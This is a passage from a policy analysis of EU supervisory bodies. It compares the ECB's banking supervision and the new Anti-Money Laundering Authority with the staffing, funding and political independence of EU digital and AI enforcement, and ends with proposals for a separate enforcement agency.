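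The banks that moved were much bigger, with average assets of 205 billion euros against 24 billion for the others, and had just gone through the comprehensive assessment. Anything else that affected only large banks after 2014 could therefore produce the same result. To address this, Haselmann and colleagues also compared significant banks of similar size with one another. Banks with fewer supervisors from their own country on the joint team reported higher risk weights. All of these banks were under the ECB, so the move itself can't explain the difference. But the teams with fewer home-country supervisors are those for banks with subsidiaries in other euro-area countries, and such banks may differ in other ways.

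Haselmann and colleagues also found drawbacks to ECB supervision. Internal models at nationally supervised banks got better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, while models at ECB-supervised banks got worse at this for the safer loans. The default probabilities that ECB-supervised banks reported also became more alike, with their spread narrowing by about 6% relative to nationally supervised banks. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treats banks more equally but knows less about them.

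Banks under the ECB also cut lending to the same firm by about 10% more than other banks did. Riskier borrowers moved to smaller banks, and nearly all of German banks' risky corporate bonds ended up there too. So some of the risk moved to banks that the ECB does not supervise directly, and the effect on the stability of the whole banking system is unclear.

Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, covered more countries, using data from 15 European credit registers to test whether banks lent less to high-risk firms after coming under ECB supervision. The version presented in 2024, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, identifies such firms by signs like missed payments. They found that banks under the ECB cut credit to very risky firms and lent more to firms without overdue loans, and that the effect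 was stronger in countries under financial stress. Several of these economists worked at the ECB, but the study deserves attention because of the scale of its data.

The two teams agree that the ECB was stricter but explain it differently. Haselmann and colleagues stress its distance from the banks, which removed a bias in favour of large ones. Altavilla and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the number and quality of the ECB's supervisors. Moving decisions out of a firm's home country helps in itself if distance matters most, but a central body without enough experts will achieve little if staffing does. Both explanations may be partly right. Germany had well-equipped supervisors before 2014, so a German study is more likely to pick up the effect of distance.

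*The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) found that significant banks reduced lending more than smaller ones around the launch, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from banks preparing for a one-off examination rather than from how the ECB supervised them afterwards.

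Stricter supervision can also have drawbacks for borrowers. According to Ampudia and Beck, firms that borrow from banks under the ECB reduced their intangible assets, such as software and patents, and increased their physical assets and cash. The change did not begin before the reform, and it did not occur in countries outside the SSM. One likely reason is that a building is better security for a loan than a patent.

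The weakest banks did less well. Götz and colleagues studied banks that entered ECB supervision with low capital. On average, 35% of these banks' loans were non-performing in 2014, and 32% still were three years later. Their income had also fallen much faster than their costs. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that the banks would have done even worse under national supervisors. Still, its findings qualify the more positive figure in the European Commission's review, which reports that the volume of non-performing loans in the EU has fallen by 64% since 2015.

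### What auditors and reviewers found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, called the SSM a "good start" in the title of its 2016 report. It mainly criticized the ECB for starting without working out how many supervisors it would need. In a 2023 report on credit risk, the auditors credited the ECB with more work on bad loans but criticized it for not raising capital requirements in proportion to each bank's risks. This fits Haselmann and colleagues' finding that the ECB is better at treating banks alike than at distinguishing between them.

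The European Commission concluded in its 2023 review that the SSM was working well and needed no major change to its founding regulation. The Commission had proposed the system but does not run it, so it was more detached here than in its review of the DMA. It relied mostly on documents and informal interviews with the ECB, national authorities and banking associations. These sources are good for finding practical problems, but they can't show whether banks are safer than they would have been without the SSM.

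The review allows a rough comparison from the pandemic, when the ECB recommended that banks stop paying dividends. The ECB estimates that this kept 28 billion euros of capital in the significant banks. All the national authorities adopted the recommendation for the smaller banks, but 925 of them still paid 2.9 billion euros in dividends between March 2020 and September 2021. The recommendation was not binding on either group, so the ECB seems to have had more influence over its banks than the national authorities had over theirs, though many of the smaller banks may have been able to afford the payments.

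After Brexit, international banks moved business from London to the euro area. The ECB found that most of their new subsidiaries fell short of its expectations and had some features of "empty shells", and it planned legal orders to correct this. OpenAI got a new lead authority for data protection when it set up a subsidiary in Dublin. A large bank gains much less by choosing Dublin over Frankfurt, because the ECB supervises it in both places and expects the local office to manage its own risks.

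### Different national laws and borrowed staff

Although the ECB is a single supervisor, the law it applies varies partly by country. Part of EU banking law is in a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Much of the rest is in a directive, which each country writes into its own legislation, and the ECB has to apply each country's version to that country's banks.

When the ECB started work, supervisors could also choose how to apply certain provisions, for example on the definition of capital. The ECB found about 120 such choices, which national authorities had made differently, and agreed on a single approach to them. It couldn't do the same where the choice belonged to governments or parliaments. In 2023 national rules on penalties and on the suitability of managers still varied. The European Commission considered the differences large enough to prevent the ECB from imposing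 appropriate penalties consistently. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that brings these rules closer together.

The ECB also depends on staff employed by national authorities. It was short of staff at first, so it concentrated its own supervisors on the largest banks. At some of the smaller significant banks, the coordinator was the only team member from the ECB, and the others came from the national authority that had supervised the bank before. The ECB had formal control over the supervision of these banks, but much of what it knew about them still came from the same national supervisors. If Haselmann and colleagues are right that the share of local supervisors affects how strict a team is, this staffing may have affected how strictly these banks were supervised.

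National staff speak the language and know the local economy and the bank's history, so replacing them would not clearly be an improvement. Even with them, some teams have lacked language skills or technical expertise. Joint teams also strain small national authorities, which have to supply members and take part in many working groups and training courses. The SSM has begun to set up regional hubs, each building knowledge of one kind of risk for the whole system. The French authority leads the first hub, which covers securitisation (bundling loans and selling them to investors).

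### Money laundering and the fall of ABLV

EU governments gave the ECB the task of keeping banks solvent but left anti-money-laundering supervision to national authorities. The case of ABLV, a Latvian bank that the ECB supervised directly, showed the weakness of that division.

In February 2018 the US Treasury accused the Latvian bank ABLV of large-scale money laundering and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Customers withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The ECB had supervised ABLV's capital and liquidity for more than three years, but it had no mandate to investigate money laundering, which was the Latvian authority's responsibility.

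Around 200 billion euros in suspicious payments passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch while the bank's main supervisor was in Denmark, which does not take part in the SSM. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Follow the money, AMLA* cites both scandals as evidence that Europe's system of controls was not working.

The ECB could improve only its access to information. Responsibility was scattered across about 50 national authorities, and in 2019 the ECB agreed to exchange information with them. Each authority assesses the risk of money laundering in its own way, so the ECB cannot easily compare the information it receives. The Court of Auditors later found that the ECB had been slow to pass on what it knew.

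### AMLA, a later copy of the model

The EU responded by creating another central supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, through *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024). The regulation's preamble attributes the old system's weaknesses to its heavy reliance on national implementation, and notes that the system lacked sufficiently effective arrangements for cross-border incidents.

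The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise 40 financial institutions or groups, including crypto companies, and coordinate the national authorities that supervise the rest. In *AMLA and ECB Banking Supervision*, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, compares AMLA's role in making supervision consistent to that of the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM).

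The two systems share many mechanisms. AMLA will have joint supervisory teams, each with a coordinator from AMLA's staff and members from the national supervisors, according to eucrim's *Tasks, powers and structures of AMLA*. The teams will prepare draft decisions for AMLA's boards. AMLA can seek to take over supervision of a firm outside the group of 40, for example if the firm keeps breaking the rules or its national supervisor fails to act on AMLA's recommendations. A national supervisor can also ask AMLA to take over supervision of a firm in exceptional circumstances.

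The ECB selects banks for direct supervision mostly by size, but a small payment company can launder more money than a large savings bank. AMLA will therefore select the firms with the highest risk among those that operate in at least six member states. A firm's business in a country counts if it reaches 20,000 customers or 50 million euros in transactions, according to Boffa's *How Europe's 40 directly supervised will be decided*. Selecting by risk fits the purpose of the law better than the ECB's limit of 30 billion euros, but it requires far more data and judgement and gives firms more room to dispute their selection.

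AMLA also has a different legal basis from the ECB. The treaties expressly allow the EU to give the ECB supervisory tasks over banks, whereas legislators created AMLA under their general power to regulate the single market. The Meroni limits on agencies, an obstacle to a central data protection authority, also apply to AMLA. By creating AMLA, legislators showed that they consider it possible to give an agency direct power over large firms, but no court has yet ruled on any of its supervisory decisions.

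The EU is also trying to avoid the ECB's problem with differing national laws. According to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), a single set of rules on money laundering will apply directly in all member states from 10 July 2027, and later for football clubs and agents. National laws will still govern the powers and organisation of national supervisors.

AMLA does not yet supervise any firm directly. The Cyprus Mail's *Europe's anti-money laundering body set to be fully operational in 2028* (2026) reports that it had hired at least 120 of a planned 432 staff by early 2026. National supervisors had until 15 August 2026 to send it data on firms that might qualify for direct supervision, and AMLA (2026) expected to complete a provisional list by the end of September. The final list of 40 firms is due in the last quarter of 2027, according to Boffa's *The 7 factors that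 will define which banks, fintechs, cryptos are selected* (2026). Direct supervision will begin in 2028, ten years after ABLV collapsed.

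## Staff, money and technical skill

AMLA plans to have 432 staff for 40 financial firms, or almost 11 per firm. The AI Office is much smaller. Its unit for evaluating the most capable models had 36 people a few days before its enforcement powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### Staff per firm

Those 36 people have to supervise an estimated 10 to 14 companies with general-purpose AI models, according to *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). The same paper counts seven companies under the DMA and 17 or 18 under the DSA's rules for the largest platforms. The table uses 12 AI developers, the middle of the range. Its DMA headcount dates back to March 2024, when campaign groups complained in *Urgent Call for Strict Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2024) that the Commission had only 80 people to enforce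 the act.

| Supervisor | Staff | Firms | Calculation | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLA, all planned staff | 432 | 40 | 432 ÷ 40 | 10.8 |
| AMLA, direct supervision only | about 216 | 40 | 216 ÷ 40 | 5.4 |
| Commission, DMA (2024) | 80 | 7 | 80 ÷ 7 | 11.4 |
| AI Office, safety unit (July 2026) | 36 | about 12 | 36 ÷ 12 | 3.0 |
| AI Office, all staff (2026) | 140 | about 12 | 140 ÷ 12 | 11.7 |

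The safety unit would have 3.6 staff per developer if there were 10 developers, and 2.6 if there were 14. The Commission gave Parliament a slightly higher headcount for the unit, "over 40", which would make 3.3 per developer.

The staffing gap between AMLA and the AI Office is smaller if only AMLA's direct supervisors are counted. According to Bruegel, only half of AMLA's staff will supervise firms directly, and the rest will do other work, such as coordinating national authorities. That leaves AMLA with 5.4 people per firm, slightly less than twice the AI Office's three. But AMLA's joint teams will also include national supervisors, who are on other payrolls and do not appear in the table. The AI Office has no standing teams of this kind.

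The AI Office's own figure depends just as much on which staff are counted. Three per firm is too low, because lawyers in a separate unit for regulation and compliance also work on enforcement. But counting all 140 staff would overstate the figure, because the AI Office also promotes AI innovation and helps national authorities apply the rest of the AI Act.

Zenner and Koomen estimate that 8 to 10 of the AI developers are also supervised in at least one other area, such as competition or online safety. For example, a DMA team, a DSA team and the AI Office look at different parts of Google's business. Adding up their staff would overstate how many people examine Google's AI models, but a DMA official who knows how Google Search works may still be able to help a colleague studying the model inside it.

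An average team size would be misleading for the 111 banks the ECB supervises, because the joint supervisory teams vary so much. The team for one large international bank can be bigger than the AI Office's whole safety unit.

Ireland's data protection authority had a budget of 19.1 million euros in 2021 and was responsible for at least 14 large technology firms. Even if it had spent the whole budget on those firms, it would have had less than 1.4 million euros for each. By comparison, the Commission collected 58 million euros in DSA supervisory fees, according to a March 2025 Euronews report that Zenner and Koomen cite. That averages more than 3 million euros for each of 17 or 18 companies.

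### How large is the shortage?

The DMA has the most staff per firm of the enforcement teams in the table, but the official in charge of much of its enforcement considered it badly understaffed. In April 2025 Olivier Guersent, then head of the Commission's competition department, told a conference that he was more than 200 people short of what he needed to properly enforce the DMA and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with companies that receive money from non-EU governments. He had taken staff from other departments to fill the gaps, as Comte reported in *'Grossly understaffed' EU competition enforcers must prioritize, Guersent says* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports his complaint differently, as having about a fifth of the staff originally expected.

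Zenner and Koomen state that the Commission has a 76% staffing shortfall for DMA supervision. They cite only Comte's report and show no calculation. The figure is at least compatible with Guersent's remarks. If 200 missing people were 76% of the staff he needed, he needed about 263 and had about 63. But his 200 covered two laws, so this can't be an exact count for the DMA. The count also leaves out the Commission's digital department, which shares the work.

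The 76% is therefore probably a manager's judgement of what his department needed. Nobody seems to have derived it from the hours a DMA case takes, and heads of department rarely understate their staffing needs. Still, Guersent had moved staff away from other enforcement work, which he had little reason to do if the DMA team was coping. In April 2026, members of the European Parliament asked for a significant increase in DMA staff, and Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera agreed that the work needs "significant resources", Agence Europe reported.

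The 80 people come to 11 per gatekeeper but only 3.5 for each of the 23 designated services, and each service has its own technical problems. The ratio per gatekeeper therefore doesn't show that there are enough staff. A ratio of staff per AI developer would have the same limitation where a developer releases several models a year.

The most specific staffing target for AI comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the recommendation without the method behind it. At AMLA's ratio of 10.8 staff per firm, supervising 12 developers would take 130 people, and supervising 14 would take about 151. Pour Demain's number is somewhat above that level and more than four times the safety unit's 36. However, AMLA's ratio is also only a plan, and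 AMLA has yet to supervise anyone.

There is some evidence that larger regulators do better work. Bruegel cites a study by Koop and Hanretty that found this among competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. They measured quality by how others perceived it, though, so the result may partly reflect that larger authorities are better known.

### Who pays

The ECB charges fees to the banks it supervises, and AMLA will charge fees to financial firms. According to Bruegel, AMLA's fees will depend on a firm's size and risk profile and are meant to match the expected cost of supervision. Riskier firms that need more supervision will therefore pay more.

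Under the DSA, each very large platform or search engine pays the Commission an annual fee in proportion to its number of users in the EU, up to a cap of 0.05% of its worldwide net income. A company with a net income of 20 billion euros pays at most 10 million euros. The cap is zero for a company that makes a loss, so it pays nothing, however many users it has and however much work it causes the Commission.

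That would be a serious flaw if legislators copied the rule for frontier developers. A developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money for years, and the profitable companies would then pay for its supervision. A fee based on turnover, on the number of users with no cap on the fee, or on the cost of evaluating a developer's models would avoid this.

Neither the DMA nor the AI Act requires supervised companies to pay the Commission a fee, so enforcement depends on the EU budget, just as the Irish authority's enforcement depends on the Irish budget. The campaign groups that complained about the DMA staffing level of 80 also wanted gatekeepers to contribute to the cost of enforcement.

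Fees make a supervisor's income more stable, because the supervisor does not have to compete each year with farm subsidies or research programmes for money. They also make it harder for a government that dislikes an investigation to cut its funding. Fees have their full effect only if the supervisor keeps the money. The DSA fee goes into the Commission's budget, and Zenner and Koomen want it to go to a separate enforcement agency instead.

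A supervisor funded by the firms it oversees might go easy on them to protect its income. The danger is smaller than with a consultant, who can lose a client by being too critical, because the law obliges the firms to pay and they can't choose another supervisor. But a fee-funded supervisor does lose income when a firm leaves the market, and the loss is larger when few firms pay. If 12 AI developers paid equal shares, the departure of one would cost the supervisor 8% of its fees. For AMLA, with 40 firms, it would be 2.5%. A reserve or public top-up could cover such a loss, so that officials could decide whether to order a model off the market without worrying about how to pay next year's salaries.

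The DSA has also had the most active enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2025* (2025) counted 86 enforcement actions under the DSA since April 2023, against 20 under the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act together. Fees are at most part of the reason, because the DSA covers more companies than the DMA, and the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against developers.

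### Hiring people who understand the models

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that the office had about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 were working on the AI Act. The Commission reported more than 140 staff in mid-2026, two years after the planned date.

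Slow recruitment explains part of the delay. The AI Office advertised its first posts, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, in March 2024. It was still filling them in December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). According to Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025), the office planned in November 2025 to hire another 53 people to centralise more enforcement in Brussels and run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision.

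The European Commission's latest call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is for about 40 contract staff during 2027. Applications closed on 8 September 2026. The AI Office wants technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff for its enforcement teams, and will divide them mainly between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. Even if all 40 joined the safety unit and nobody left, it would have 76 people, or 6.3 per developer.

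Annual public funding also makes recruitment for these posts uncertain. It depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel it. The AI Office had its full powers before it knew whether it could pay for the additional staff to use them.

Applicants to the AI Office must be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American specialists. They must also pass an EU selection test and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The Commission's fastest DMA fines took 13 months, so a new investigator could leave before the end of a first case. Because of the six-year limit, the AI Office will also keep losing people who have learned how a particular developer works.

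Pay also limits whom the AI Office can recruit. Legal and policy staff could expect roughly 4,100 to 8,600 euros a month under the 2024 call, according to RegImpact's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*. EU staff rules govern these contracts, so the office cannot simply outbid developers for researchers.

The EU's AI Office also competes with other public bodies for staff. Britain set up its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, outside much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. The institute started with 100 million pounds, more than twice the AI Office's 46.5 million euros, and at least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* explains that Poland chose to create one new AI regulator partly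 because specialists are scarce and it did not want its own authorities to compete for them. The AI Office and the 27 member states also compete with each other, since they all need people for their part of the AI Act.

The Commission told Parliament that most people in the AI Office's safety unit have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The new call adds other fields, including biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

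### Outside evaluators and computing power

A supervisor that lacks specialists can borrow them, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do for evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already helps the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in 2026, before the Commission could demand access for itself.

Borrowing outside experts works only if enough qualified people are available. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. Many people who know these models well learned about them by working for a developer or testing models under contract. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to be lenient, even when the Commission is paying for the current assessment.

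Zenner and Koomen warn that experts with undisclosed ties give companies a way to influence the rules that bind them. They propose a standing register in which outside advisers disclose past and present business with supervised companies, and a waiting period before anyone advises on a former client. They would also let people bring complaints about conflicts of interest to an independent board. Because the field is so small, a strict waiting period could exclude the only people who know a certain type of model. Disclosure carries much less of that risk, and the Commission has some experience with it. After discussions with civil society groups, it introduced measures to disclose which participants in its public DMA workshops have links to gatekeepers.

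Hiring people directly from industry raises a similar problem. In its 2026 recruitment call, the AI Office accepts lawyers who gained their experience representing regulated companies, and applies conflict-of-interest rules to the posts. These lawyers know how a company prepares its answers to a request for information, which is useful to the authority sending the request.

Evaluators also need computing power. If they test a model through a programming interface, it runs on the developer's machines, and the developer may be able to see what they are testing. To run a copy themselves, they need powerful chips, secure storage and engineers who can operate both. The 2026 call includes specialists in AI chips and in the infrastructure for training and running models, so the AI Office evidently wants this expertise on its staff.

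The ECB's backlog in approving banks' internal risk models suggests that an AI supervisor could also fall behind. Unlike a bank, which keeps its old model while it waits for approval, an AI developer can release a new model while evaluators are still working on the last one.

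## Independence from governments and from the supervised firms

A supervisor with enough staff can still be lenient with a firm. A national authority may protect companies that its country depends on, and a central body with political responsibilities may trade enforcement for concessions such as lower tariffs. Moving cases from the Irish regulator to the European Commission makes favouritism towards local firms less likely, but the Commission also negotiates with the American government.

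### Who may give a supervisor instructions

EU law protects the independence of data protection authorities more strictly than that of most other regulators. Under Article 52 of the GDPR, their members may not take instructions from anybody. A country may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The GDPR still allows a government or parliament to appoint the members.

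The EU treaties forbid the ECB from taking instructions from governments or other EU institutions. The national supervisors on its Supervisory Board must act in the interest of the EU as a whole.

The treaties also require the European Commission to be independent of governments, but they do not separate its enforcement decisions from its other business. Commissioners decide jointly, so the trade commissioner has a say in a fine on Google. The president can make any commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can dismiss them all. EU law protects national regulators from political influence as well as from firms, but de Streel and Meyers point out that it does not protect the Commission in this way when it acts as a regulator. They quote Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, who said in 2022 that the Commission could not enforce data protection law the way it enforces the DMA and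 the DSA, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to do so.

Formal guarantees seem to help, but only if governments respect them. Koop and Hanretty linked the quality of competition authorities' work to their formal independence, as well as to their size. Other research that Bruegel cites found no benefit from formal independence where governments kept some control in practice. Firms can influence regulators too. In one American study, regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them, though these banks may also have had better lawyers.

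### The dispute over Ireland's authority

Some of the evidence on Ireland is undisputed. Its data protection authority proposed low fines or none in large cases, and the EDPB repeatedly overruled it. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the authority's three commissioners. Zenner and Koomen list this among several contested appointments to European regulators. Relying on campaigners, they also write that the authority has never completed an inquiry into Google.

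The authority has answered charges of leniency by pointing to the size of its fines, and Helen Dixon, its former head, accused some critics of political motives. The appointment also has an innocent explanation, since someone who has worked for Meta knows how the company operates. The appointee shares decisions with two colleagues. But a government that wanted to dispel suspicion would probably have chosen someone else.

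The critics infer favouritism from the draft decisions, the appointment and Ireland's economic interest. They cite no instruction from an Irish minister to treat a company leniently. According to Zenner and Koomen, Ireland has also resisted plans for central regulators to protect its role as host to American platforms. That makes an economic motive plausible, but a sincere preference for settling cases quietly would have produced much the same drafts.

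Ireland's leniency came to light because other authorities objected. But those authorities cannot block a Commission decision, so most of the evidence about political influence on the Commission comes from leaks.

### The Commission and American tariff threats

The Commission decided its DMA cases against Apple and Meta in April 2025, about a month after the DMA's target date. Zenner and Koomen write that it delayed the decisions after the United States threatened tariffs. Trade tension may explain the delay, but cases of this size often run late without it.

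A competition case outside the DMA provides better evidence. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, planned to announce a fine on Google's advertising business on 1 September 2025, but did not. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025), three people with knowledge of the matter blamed questions from the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. The EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's team had shelved the fine after Šefčovič objected.

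The Commission said only that the investigation was ongoing. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body on competition, called the delay an alarming precedent. The American government was apparently divided as well, since MLex reported that a US official named Slater wanted the advertising cases kept out of the trade talks.

The Commission imposed the fine four days after the planned date. The fine was 3.5 billion dollars, and President Trump threatened new tariffs in response, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). If the sources are right, a trade commissioner was able to delay a finished competition decision, but for less than a week.

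The allegations about Google's DMA fine are more serious. On 21 April 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission had delayed the fine although it had found abuse, according to Newsquawk (2026). Heise's *Halt of Google fine?*, citing Handelsblatt and another outlet, reports that the Commission had planned to announce a fine in the billions in March, and that von der Leyen intervened personally to suspend it indefinitely. According to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, sources told the Austrian newspaper Der Standard that she wanted to avoid antagonising Trump.

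The Commission gave a different reason for the delay. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 8 May that Google's proposed solution was "simply not strong enough" and that the company was getting more time to improve it (Foo, 2026, *Google has bit more time to address concerns in EU investigation*). Later that month, he said the Commission cared more about future compliance than about "simply issuing a fine" (Reuters, 2026, *EU plans to fine Google high triple-digit million euro sum, Handelsblatt reports*).

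No documents support either account. The campaign groups that protested to von der Leyen conceded in their letter, published by Check My Ads (2026), that nobody had confirmed the reported decision. In *Exchanges between Commission President, DG Competition and College of Commissioners*, a request under the EU's access-to-documents rules, Margarida da Silva asked for the president's communications about the fine. The file name of one reply contains the words "no documents held", which would be consistent with the president never intervening or with her doing so by telephone.

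On 23 July the Commission fined Google €460 million over its search results and €430 million over the Play Store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The White House was due to impose new tariffs the next day, so the Commission was evidently willing to risk a clash by then. A White House spokesperson called such fines "extortion", Axios reports.

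If the anonymous sources are right, American pressure delayed the decision by about four months and may have made the fine smaller. But Google had improved its proposals in the meantime, and the Commission credited it with "substantial progress towards compliance" on search. A regulator without trade worries might also have waited for those changes and reduced the fine.

Ribera maintains that the treaties oblige the Commission to enforce its digital rules, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaffirms commitment to Digital Markets Act enforcement*. But in its resolution of 7 July, *Competition policy* (2026), the European Parliament asked the Commission to strengthen the independence of competition enforcement and to assess the case for a separate European competition authority.

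Political pressure could also make the Commission too harsh. Bruegel warns that the Commission might punish American firms in the hope of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission documents on digital policy about four times a year until 2019 and 48 times a year since. The increase suggests a change in political mood, but it isn't evidence that any company received an unfair fine.

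The companies also apply pressure. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from 97 million euros in 2021 to 151 million in 2025, according to Zenner and Koomen, and the five largest American platforms had more than one meeting a day with the Commission.

### Bruegel's enforcement game

Bruegel uses a simple game-theory model to explain how a threat of tariffs can stop the EU from enforcing its digital rules. The EU chooses whether to enforce them against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to impose a tariff.

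Enforcement is worth $B$ to the EU and costs the United States $L$. A trade war costs the EU $D_{EU}$ and the United States $D_{US}$. Bruegel assumes that $B > L > 0$, so enforcement creates more value than it destroys, and that $D_{EU} > B$, so a trade war costs the EU more than enforcement is worth to it. The table gives the EU's payoff first. The numbers in brackets illustrate the case where $B = 3$, $L = 2$, $D_{EU} = 5$ and $D_{US} = 1$.

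| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | $B - D_{EU},\ -L - D_{US}$ (−2, −3) | $B,\ -L$ (3, −2) |
| EU does not enforce | $-D_{EU},\ -D_{US}$ (−5, −1) | $0,\ 0$ (0, 0) |

Suppose first that neither side can commit in advance. Regardless of what the other does, the EU gains 3 by enforcing and the United States loses 1 by imposing a tariff. So the EU enforces, the United States imposes no tariff, and the payoffs are 3 for the EU and −2 for the United States.

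Now suppose the United States convinces the EU that it will answer any enforcement with a tariff, even if the tariff also hurts the United States. The EU can then enforce and get −2, or hold back and get 0, so it holds back. The threat improves the American result from −2 to 0 without the United States having to impose the tariff.

Delegation is meant to take away the EU's option of holding back. If an independent agency enforces the rules and the Commission cannot stop it, only the top row of the table remains. The United States then gets −3 with a tariff and −2 without one, so it has no reason to impose a tariff, and the outcome is the first result again. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) calls this "burning the bridge", after an army that makes its own retreat impossible so that the enemy will believe it means to fight.

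Bruegel cites the example of Britain, where the US State Department threatened retaliation in January 2026 when Ofcom, the independent British regulator, began investigating X. Bruegel considers the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, but Ofcom's independence did not stop the US from making it.

### Does the other government believe it?

The argument for delegation works only if the United States believes that nobody can overrule the agency. Suppose it thinks there is a probability $p$ that a tariff will make European politicians reverse a decision. A tariff then costs $D_{US}$ and recovers $L$ with probability $p$, so it is worthwhile if

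$$p > \frac{D_{US}}{L}$$

With the numbers above, the United States would retaliate if it thought the chance of a reversal was above one half. An independent agency can lower $p$, but not to zero, because the EU could still amend the law, cut the agency's budget or appoint more lenient leaders.

Foreign governments could also press for changes to the rules themselves. The EU shelved a planned digital levy in 2021 under American pressure. In 2024 it dropped a requirement from a proposed certification scheme for cloud services after the United States threatened to shut European firms out of public contracts. Bruegel presents both as evidence of how the Commission gives in to pressure. But an enforcement agency would not have made either decision, because both were about what the rules should be.

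Another assumption is that retaliation hurts the United States and that its government cares. If that government wants tariffs anyway, for revenue or for domestic political reasons, it will impose them whatever the EU does. The EU should then enforce, because holding back would gain it nothing. The danger is a government that punishes enforcement specifically, perhaps to intimidate other countries considering similar rules. An agency that could not back down would then cause a trade war that the Commission would have avoided.

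How much this matters depends on the probability of retaliation, $q$. The EU's expected gain is $B - qD_{EU}$ with an agency and 0 if the Commission gives in. Delegation therefore benefits the EU only if $q < B / D_{EU}$, which is 60% in the example. Bruegel acknowledged in 2025 that the United States might still retaliate, but argued that it would get nothing in return. The tariff would still hurt European carmakers.

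American threats have become somewhat less credible since the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president needed Congress's authorisation for certain tariffs. He can still retaliate against foreign measures that he considers discriminatory, and can do so without tariffs. In December 2025, for example, the United States imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. A fixed term, which protects the head of an agency from dismissal, would not prevent such restrictions.

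The game also allows only full enforcement or none, while a real regulator can delay a decision, reduce a fine or accept a weaker remedy. If the reports are right, the Commission delayed its decision on Google by some months and reduced the fine. An independent agency would have the same options. Its leaders would have less reason to use them because of car tariffs, but they might still worry about provoking politicians who could change the agency's mandate.

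### Three proposals for an agency

Bruegel, Zenner and Koomen, and de Streel and Meyers all want to take enforcement out of the Commission, but they disagree about how much.

| | Bruegel | Zenner and Koomen | de Streel and Meyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | DSA | DMA, DSA and AI Act, plus some GDPR and Data Act cases | Potentially all EU digital laws, for firms operating across the EU |
| Staff | 200–250 | 450–500 | No figure |
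| Model | AMLA | AMLA | The banking system (SSM) |
| Who decides | An executive board | A chair and five full-time members | The agency, with national regulators taking part |

In September 2025 Bruegel favoured an agency with wide powers over digital enforcement. By March 2026 it recommended an agency only for the DSA, which it considers the most exposed to political pressure because of its connection to free speech. It wants to leave the DMA with the Commission for now, since DMA cases overlap with competition law and two enforcers might punish a company twice for the same conduct.

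Bruegel objects to moving the AI Office's specialists to an agency because the AI Act is still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed amendments before the Act had fully taken effect. If the specialists moved, the people drafting the next amendments would lose their advice.

The concern is reasonable, but it leaves the recommendation somewhat at odds with the evidence. The best-documented reports of political interference involve Google's advertising business and the DMA, and the agency Bruegel proposes would handle neither.

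Zenner and Koomen want a Digital Enforcement Agency that covers all three laws. They would create it during the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget period by converting an existing body that manages EU health and digital programmes. They expect the law to be more settled by then. That seems likely for the DMA but less certain for AI, where a new kind of model could make the rules outdated again.

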